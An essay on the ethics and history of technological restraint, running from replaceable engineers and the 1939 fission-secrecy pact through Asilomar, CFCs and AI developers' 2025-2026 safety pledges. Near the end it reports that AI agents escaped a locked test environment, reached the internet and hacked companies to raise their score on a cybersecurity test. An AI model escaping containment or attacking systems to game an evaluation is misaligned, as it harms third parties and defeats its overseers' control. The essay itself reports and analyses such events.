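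The engineer at firm A might say that if she doesn't approve the product, someone else will. Her prediction may well be correct. As Slate Star Codex notes, an employer doesn't need the average person to accept its offer, only enough qualified people. Even if each of 50 other engineers is 90% likely to refuse, at least one will almost certainly accept. The excuse is weaker if she has rare skills, and so fewer possible replacements, or if her refusal would encourage others to refuse.

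AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) applies the same reasoning to AI. It adds that even people with normal values may deploy a system that could kill everyone, because their personal share of the risk can be small compared with the benefit to them. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a cynical version in which developers assume that someone else will build the technology, so they might as well get rich before they die. It warns that such explanations often oversimplify human psychology, but says this one may be partly true.

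An engineer's refusal can have an effect even if she is replaceable, because finding a replacement can take time. Suppose her refusal has a 20% chance of delaying the launch by two months and otherwise makes no difference. The expected delay is 0.2 × 60, or 12 days. If the untested product would seriously injure one person a day, her refusal prevents 12 injuries on average. If it would injure one person a year, her refusal prevents about 0.03, so it would take around 30 such refusals to prevent one injury. She might reasonably give up her job in the first case but not in the second.

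The calculation assumes that the harm stops on a fixed date, for instance when a new law bans the product. If the product would instead stay on sale for three years no matter when it was launched, a delay would mostly postpone the injuries, unless someone used the extra time to find the fault.

### One's own part in a wrong

Counting days treats a refusal as valuable only for what it prevents. Many philosophers reject this because they think people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, beyond their responsibility for how things turn out. A getaway driver can't defend himself by proving the gang had a second driver waiting. One participant in the LessWrong thread made a similar point about science, writing that a scam artist who steals less than the average scam artist is still stealing.

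Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered work on chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. An older colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams objected that utilitarians, who judge acts by their total consequences, find it too easy to conclude that George should accept. He argued that they treat George's deepest commitments as one more item in the calculation, even though George would have to do the work himself.

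One objection is that George's refusal may protect his conscience but harm others, since his family loses an income and the weapons arrive sooner. But someone who holds this view doesn't have to think he should refuse whatever the consequences. They can accept that he prevents less harm by refusing if someone else would take the job, and still hold him responsible for what he does if he accepts. They do have to explain how closely involved in a wrong someone must be to share responsibility for it, since the engineer who signs a false safety certificate has a much larger part in the launch than the person who cleans her office.

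### Staying in order to influence

George's colleague also suggests that a reluctant participant could do some good. Suppose the untested product would otherwise be on sale for three years, or 1,095 days, before the law removes it. The engineer's refusal would prevent 12 days of harm on average, or about 1.1% of the total. Customers would be better off if she stayed and reduced the harm by more than that. One small safety improvement might be enough. But if she has only a 10% chance of getting a change accepted, the change must reduce the harm by at least 11%. It must also be one that her replacement wouldn't have made.

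People also overestimate how much they will do with influence once they have it. Yarkoni knew at least half a dozen researchers who had told him they would stop cutting corners once they had a better position, and as far as he knew, none really had. Once hired, they still needed tenure, and later their students needed jobs. By then, changing course would also have meant admitting to colleagues that 15 years of their own work should not be trusted. Shah disagreed with most of the essay but agreed completely with this part.

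People make the same argument about AI developers. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate* recounts how a group left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, saying they would put safety first. Prominent people in AI safety encouraged engineers to join. The post argues that the company has since shifted towards selling models to Amazon and the military, while many of its supporters have kept recommending it. *What just happened?* more broadly criticises people who accepted arguments about how to make advanced AI go well but almost never objected when others misused those arguments.

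Whether such people were wrong to stay depends on what they changed, which outsiders can rarely see. An engineer who stays to have influence can at least decide in advance what would make her leave, and tell someone who will hold her to it. Otherwise she may find a new reason to wait every year, as Yarkoni's acquaintances did.

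## Six historical cases of restraint and its failure

An engineer who resigns from firm A never learns what would have happened if she had stayed. Historians can come a little closer to answering that kind of question about past decisions, because letters and minutes record what people expected their rivals to do. For each of six well-known cases, it helps to ask what people gave up by holding back, who moved first, whether rivals followed, and what kept them from backing out.

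### Keeping nuclear fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next in *Scientists with a secret*. Britain's leading physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable and scientific secrecy wrong. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he had patented his ideas.

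In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, saying he might cable later if American scientists agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

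The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi until he agreed to abide by the majority's wishes, and the *Physical Review* held back the group's papers. Within weeks, they and their friends had nearly secured a wider pact to delay publication. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait. Under the pact, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals wouldn't print them yet.

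Joliot-Curie decided to publish. He believed in open science and thought bombs were many years away. His team wanted funding to develop nuclear power, and that funding might be hard to get if others published first. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway, and an American news service had wrongly reported that their result was already public. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have made the pact more believable.

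So the French were partly in a stag hunt, and they had too little reason to trust the other physicists to cooperate. They had learned from Fermi's letter that they had a competitor, and nothing in it suggested that he might wait. But a more trusted messenger would not have answered Joliot-Curie's objection to secrecy itself, or his worry about leaks.

In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate alarmed scientists in Britain and Germany enough that they wrote to their governments, and official research began in both countries. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, blames the collapse of the pact largely on Joliot-Curie's refusal. But Fermi had also wanted to publish all along, and George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide for Columbia, gave up without knowing how many other laboratories had agreed to wait.

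Szilard tried again in 1940, first asking the *Physical Review* not to print his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also suggested paying young physicists who kept quiet, because publishing was how they made their names. Then Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but this time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and spent the war short of the rare alternative, deuterium. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

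The final breach came in June 1940, when two Berkeley scientists published a step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The journals would eventually publish sensitive papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, with no help from the government.

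Breit's plan and the 1939 plan both protected authors' claims to priority. But by the time of Breit's plan, German troops were overrunning France, and scientists in the countries at war had already stopped publishing. An American who kept quiet was therefore less likely to lose credit for a discovery to scientists in Paris. Breit also needed only the editors to agree, rather than every author at every laboratory.

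### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal with the physicists' attempt of 1939, but this one worked. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them observed the ban.

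Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to hold back. In 1971 his laboratory was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists, some of whom shared the worry, and postponed the experiment. Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned animal genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco. Cohen and Boyer later held the patents on the method. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes what the postponement meant for Mertz, whose part in developing the method went largely unrecognised.

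By 1973 new enzymes had made it easy to join DNA from almost any two sources. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy turned to Berg, who assembled a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974 (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg remembered one member, Norton Zinder, saying that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The committee asked scientists to hold off on two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. Biologists could carry on with almost everything else, and the pause lasted about seven months.

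That made it easy to obey. Rivals also had reason to take the people behind it seriously. The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had done as much as anyone to develop the method, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They were giving up work they could have done themselves. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments he had already begun and sent colleagues around the world 16 pages on why the restrictions should be tighter.

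In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They argued for three days about which experiments needed which precautions, and Watson now wanted to end the pause without the strict rules being proposed. On the last evening a lawyer explained how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their laboratories. Fredrickson, who later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), thinks these warnings made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The next day only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the proposed safeguards. A day after that, an NIH committee adopted the safeguards as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, so a scientist who ignored them risked losing her funding.

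Historians disagree about how public-spirited Asilomar was. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars have long criticised it as insular self-regulation. The historian Susan Wright is harsher in an email quoted in *Spineless again*, a post by the campaign group Biosafety Now. She thinks the organisers designed the meeting to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls, and so had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, defends leaving those uses out because they were far off, while the experiments were about to happen. But he also says the participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned the scientists about roughly this.

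Money was involved too. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg knew about the application and disliked patenting academic work, but he worried that publicity might derail the safety discussions. At Asilomar, Robert Helling, a co-author not named on the application, asked Cohen about it, and Cohen refused to discuss it. Stanford argued that a patent would let it demand safe practices from companies that used the method. Yi finds little evidence that the patent had this effect, and mentions that a San Francisco group broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

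None of this shows that the worry about safety was fake. Berg shelved his own experiment three years before anyone filed a patent, when he faced no legal threat. The motives for the later restraint are harder to judge, because conscience and fear of regulation both favoured a careful compromise. The insulin race is a better test of conscience alone, because by then there was a fortune to be made, and at least one group failed that test.

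The experiments proved much safer than people had feared. Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of them without any documented harm to public health. The pause therefore probably prevented no epidemic, though nobody could have known that in 1974. Berg thinks it did help win the public's trust, and scientists avoided restrictive national legislation. He doubts a similar meeting would succeed now on questions such as embryo research, where people have money at stake and have already taken sides.

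### Giving up biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. No treaty yet required this, and the United States did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. Both countries then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections.

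Nixon gave up little when he renounced biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker, who wrote a history of the decision from declassified papers, found that officials doubted the weapons would be much use in war. The United States could already answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and its advisers feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also had political reasons for a gesture, because he was under pressure over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had campaigned against the weapons for years, but it is hard to say how much they influenced a decision that already made military sense.

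The Soviet Union cheated almost at once. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on secret weapons work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

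Some of the deception took place at Asilomar. According to the South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), Soviet molecular biologists had agreed to work on weapons in return for much larger budgets, and their delegates "played dumb" there. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that military uses were outside the meeting's scope. At the end, a Soviet spokesman told the other scientists that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

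The United States continued to forgo biological weapons after discovering that the Soviet Union had cheated, because its restraint had never depended on Soviet compliance. As long as biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, the United States was better off without them whatever the Soviet Union did. The convention restrained only governments that were willing to obey it.

### Volvo's seat belt

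Volvo gave up a competitive advantage by letting other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt for free. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had previously designed aircraft ejector seats, developed the belt, which crosses both the chest and the hips. Volvo began fitting it in 1959.

Volvo lost whatever fees it might have charged, and the chance to be the only company selling the belt. That may not have been much, because other inventors had already patented belts with three anchor points, and a carmaker that didn't want to pay might have found another design. Volvo also gained a reputation for safety that it has advertised ever since. Most accounts of its reasons come from the company itself, so it is hard to tell how far it expected this reward.

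Rivals were slow to follow, even with free access. The United States began requiring lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars in 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore them. The share reached about 40% by 1987, after many states had made wearing a belt compulsory. Volvo's decision removed one excuse for not fitting a good belt, but it took laws to get the belt into most cars and to get most people to wear it.

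### Lead in petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stops an engine from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. Midgley also knew that alcohol prevented knocking, and had applied for a patent on an alcohol blend. The historian William Kovarik has documented that the company's researchers promoted alcohol fuels before they found the lead additive. But General Motors could control the use of lead, and it couldn't control alcohol because anyone could distil it. In 1925 Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only known material that would do the job.

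In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors owned with Standard Oil of New Jersey, suspended sales in May 1925 while the Surgeon General held a conference and appointed experts. In January 1926 the experts reported that they had found no good grounds for a ban, though they recommended more research. Sales resumed, and for about forty years scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

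Leaded petrol in 1925 doesn't fit the description of a competitive trap very well, though people sometimes call it one. Ethyl held the patents, so no rival could have taken over the market for the additive if Ethyl had stopped selling it. Sun Oil introduced an unleaded petrol in 1927 and competed with it for decades. Lead did have advantages, since a refiner needed only a few grams per gallon, while alcohol had to make up a tenth of the fuel or more and could separate if water got in. But the companies had enough freedom to choose a more expensive fuel, and their executives preferred the profits. The case therefore better supports the claim that rewards predict conduct than the claim that competition leaves no choice.

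Law and engineering together finally ended leaded petrol in the United States. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce other pollution, and lead ruins the converters. Regulators then tightened the limits on lead in petrol until a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

### CFCs and DuPont

Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which seemed an ideal replacement for the toxic gases in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence but promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

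Other companies acted before DuPont did. In 1975 Johnson Wax said it would remove CFCs from its aerosols, for which cheap alternatives existed, and in 1978 the United States banned most such uses. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners. DuPont looked for substitutes but largely stopped around 1980, because they would have cost several times as much as CFCs and nobody was required to buy them.

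In 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chief executive still refused three senators' request to honour the old promise. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced it would phase out CFCs entirely.

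In their 1997 article "There's money in the air", James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that DuPont saw that it could profit from substitutes if regulation forced customers to switch. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could afford the change. But DuPont had no substitutes ready to sell for most uses when it changed position, which makes it less likely that it was following a long-standing commercial plan. The timing suggests that evidence mattered as well. Either honesty or calculation could explain the 1988 announcement, but a calculating executive would have had little reason to make the same commitment in 1975.

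Unlike DuPont's promise, the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 richer members helped poorer ones pay to phase out CFCs. When emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012, scientists used air measurements to trace much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon after they published their findings, and other countries didn't abandon the ban.

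### Why one defector mattered in Paris

| Case | Cost of holding back | Who moved first | Did rivals follow? | What kept them to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Credit and research money | Szilard | Most agreed; Paris published | Nothing |
| Fission, 1940 | The same, but less to lose | Szilard, then Breit | Yes, in America | Fear of Germany; journal editors |
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months' delay on some experiments | Berg | Yes | Reputation, then funding rules |
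| Biological weapons | Little for a nuclear power | United States | The Soviet Union signed and cheated | For the US, the weapons' low value |
| Seat belts | Possible patent fees | Volvo | Slowly | Law |
| Leaded petrol | Profits from a patent | Cities, by banning it | Only briefly | Nothing until the 1970s |
| CFCs | Small for DuPont, larger for some users | Johnson Wax | Yes, after the treaty | Law, trade penalties, substitutes |

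The 1939 case is the only one in which a single defector was enough to end restraint, partly because the physicists were trying to protect a secret, which any laboratory could reveal by publishing. With ozone, every tonne of CFCs kept out of the air helps, so if a country with a tenth of production cheats, the other nine tenths of the reduction still counts. Recombinant DNA fell between the two, because one reckless laboratory could have released a dangerous microbe, but the chance of that was smaller if fewer laboratories did the experiments.

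Individual choices seem to have changed the outcome most where few people had to agree and they gave up little by holding back. Pegram could keep the carbon figure secret with one request. Berg and ten other signatories could stop a field for seven months because they included its leaders. With seat belts and CFCs, millions of buyers and dozens of manufacturers had to change, and only some did so voluntarily before governments required the rest to follow. Voluntary restraint reached a similar limit in biology once there was real money to be made from cloning insulin.

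But the laws and substitutes depended on what individuals did. Molina and Rowland investigated a product that was generally thought harmless, and Rowland spent years arguing in public for a ban. DuPont's work on substitutes faded when regulation looked unlikely and resumed when it looked likely. The company responded to its incentives both times, and people outside it changed those incentives.

### The cases nobody remembers

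Six famous cases are a poor sample, because a technology that a committee quietly dropped usually leaves only a file in an archive. People remember Asilomar partly because scientists have held it up as a model ever since, and participants such as Berg and Fredrickson wrote much of its history. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls its reputation "near-mythic". People also remember disasters, such as leaded petrol and the Soviet weapons programme.

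Selective coverage can badly distort how often restraint appears to work. Suppose people try to hold back 100 technologies and succeed with 40. If historians write about 90% of the failures but only 30% of the successes, readers will find 54 failures and 12 successes, and conclude that restraint works about 18% of the time instead of 40%. If historians instead covered a larger share of the successes, restraint would appear to work more often than it does.

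Matthijs Maas, a researcher on technology law, has tried to identify overlooked cases of restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog, he argues that people more readily remember weapons that were built and arms control that failed, so they underestimate how often restraint has worked. Of some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", weapons meant to scatter radioactive material. Edward Teller, who had pressed for secrecy in 1939, later planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas has said that his list includes about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which need much more study.

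The causes vary widely, and conscience is only one of them. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Political infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. Cost as well as danger counted against nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries may explain more of the decline. He attributes only a few of the decisions to genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure.

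The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test that fits the dispute about virtue better. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for people who could have expected substantial value from a technology and held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Berg's postponed experiment might qualify, although his own staff would have been among the first people at risk. Nixon's decision fits less well, because he had so little to gain from the weapons. A programme that a government dropped to save money would fail the test.

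Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, is the clearest candidate for restraint among the cases AI Impacts investigated. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. That estimate depends on many guesses about a technology nobody has used at scale. The value would also go to the world as a whole more than to whoever paid for it, so countries may be holding back partly because each would rather someone else did the work. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on this case and two others, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine.

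Sceptics can always say that an abandoned technology was never worth having, which Maas considers one of the ways people explain restraint away. As with the rule about overwhelming advantages, the fair test is what people thought at the time, and in several of his cases they thought development was inevitable. There is also less evidence for older cases, because many past technologies left few traces, as Critical Maas' *No True Scotland* points out.

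Longer lists still can't show how often restraint succeeds. Both collections consist of technologies that people didn't pursue, so they include few failed attempts at restraint. To estimate a success rate, someone would have to choose the technologies first, for example every weapon that a government's advisers warned against in a given decade, and then find out what happened to each. The collections refute the claim that powerful technologies always get built, but they can't be used to estimate how likely the next attempt at restraint is to succeed.

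The cases offer some clues about when restraint is more likely. Maas thinks countries and firms have held back more easily when a technology needed long development with an uncertain reward, produced nothing profitable to sell along the way, and belonged to a single institution that could cancel it. Teller's giant bomb met all three conditions. Leaded petrol met only the third, and the institution that could have cancelled it was profiting from it.

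## Restraint and competition among AI developers

AI developers meet none of the three conditions under which Maas thinks restraint comes more easily. They sell new models every few months, their investors expect large rewards, and several firms would carry on if one of them stopped.

If incentives decide what AI developers do, we would expect them to weaken pledges that hurt their business and that rivals don't match, and to hold back mainly after an accident or when a lawsuit or new law threatens them. If people of good character can coordinate an industry, we would expect some firm to give up something valuable before anyone forces it to, and others to follow.

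Promises that require little sacrifice are likely whether character matters or only incentives do, so they are weak evidence for either view. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two views equally likely. She expects a rival to match such a promise with probability 90% if character matters and 75% if only incentives do. If the rival matches it, her confidence that character matters rises from 50% to only about 55%. If instead a firm gives up months of its lead unprompted, which she thought 30% likely if character matters and 10% likely if it doesn't, her confidence rises from 50% to 75%.

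### Pledges that firms withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

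Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. In the new text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

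This is close to what the incentive view predicts, but rivals had matched part of the policy. Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that some companies had copied its filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic kept the stricter safeguards it had introduced in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, but gave up its promise about future safeguards. Keeping that promise might have stopped its work altogether. The future safeguards included protecting its models from theft by the most capable states, which a RAND report that Anthropic cites calls "currently not possible".

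Anthropic also blamed its tests. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and to use that moment to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which didn't prove they were dangerous. Longer laboratory trials were ambiguous too, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. This uncertainty is a real problem, because firms can't easily agree to stop at a threshold if they can't tell when they have crossed it. It would also be welcome to a firm looking for a way out.

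Under the new policy, Anthropic must delay in two situations, both involving AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match their precautions, and delay until it can. It does not have to delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless.

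The second commitment resembles a pledge that takes effect only if everyone signs. If there are four competitors and each is 80% likely to show that it is careful, the chance that all four do is 41%. Anthropic itself also judges the evidence. However, if the company relies heavily on the argument that others are creating similar risks anyway, the policy requires approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

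Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" This loss of trust may be the most lasting damage from the change, because a developer deciding whether to hold back has to guess whether others will keep their word. In Anthropic's defence, it withdrew the promise openly and in advance, whereas a company that wanted to deceive people could have left the promise in place until it needed to break it. But the withdrawal also showed that Anthropic had always been able to rewrite the promise.

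Google's pledge on weapons lasted longer. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. That autumn it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, while Amazon and Microsoft stayed in. Google withdrew partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, and partly because it lacked some of the certifications it needed.

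In February 2025 Google deleted the list of AI uses it had pledged to avoid. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on military work a year earlier. Google's leaders may sincerely have changed their minds about working with democratic governments. But Google's main rivals for that work never matched the pledge, and Google eventually gave it up, as the incentive view predicts. That view has more trouble explaining why Google kept the pledge for seven years.

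### Two refusals before the summer

In early 2026, around the time it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which threatens its business with the military and military contractors. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to resist the same pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

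This is good evidence of a costly refusal. No accident came before it, no law required it, and the penalty came from one of the most powerful customers a company can have. Anthropic may have recovered some of the loss through its reputation with staff and other customers, but it couldn't have counted on that. It is much weaker evidence that other companies follow. Many employees of rival firms wanted to, but their employers seem to have seen a chance to win the work. If one of them took it, Anthropic's refusal may have affected the military's choice of supplier more than its capabilities.

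Anthropic also held back a model that spring. On 7 April it revealed that the model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches).

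Amodei estimated the lost lead himself, and a company that released a hacking tool could expect lawsuits and angry governments. But if the dates are right, Anthropic was holding back its strongest model in the same month it withdrew its promise to do so. A company can therefore be more restrained than its written pledges suggest, as well as less.

### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They had then hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

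A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the American government to back an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

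These employees risked little by signing. Senior executives signed too, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI supported the idea as a company. The letter hardly defied the companies' leaders, and it committed no firm to anything. The breach probably helped to attract signatures, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had already called, on 4 June, for a globally coordinated way to pause.

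The letter was more useful as information, because a firm's staff could now see that many people at rival firms were also worried. They still couldn't see whether a rival's executives would slow down once doing so became expensive. The signers said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but people in a stag hunt would make the same complaint.

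### Letting outsiders in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei wrote that two things had persuaded him that AI companies must slow down. First, since about the summer, AI had been helping to build its successors, which made progress much faster. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought every company should act as if it had been responsible for the attack, and admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

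He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access". Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally they would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents, as bank supervisors who work inside banks sometimes do. Fudenberg and Koh suggested much the same arrangement for firms that want to agree to go slowly.

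Altman agreed the same day. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called the evaluators a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could instead keep new abilities from the public.

On 29 September President Donald Trump met AI executives at the White House and presented a voluntary accord. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and that Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The accord was weaker than what Amodei and Altman had already promised, because an independent auditor need not have anything like an employee's access.

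Both companies were more guarded once they had to agree terms with evaluators. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication, because they feared for their trade secrets. Three days later Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. It told Reuters that those it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

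Anthropic then largely did what it had promised. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, and that METR would publish its results. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The finding alarmed many researchers, and a company that wanted only good publicity might have preferred that it not be published.

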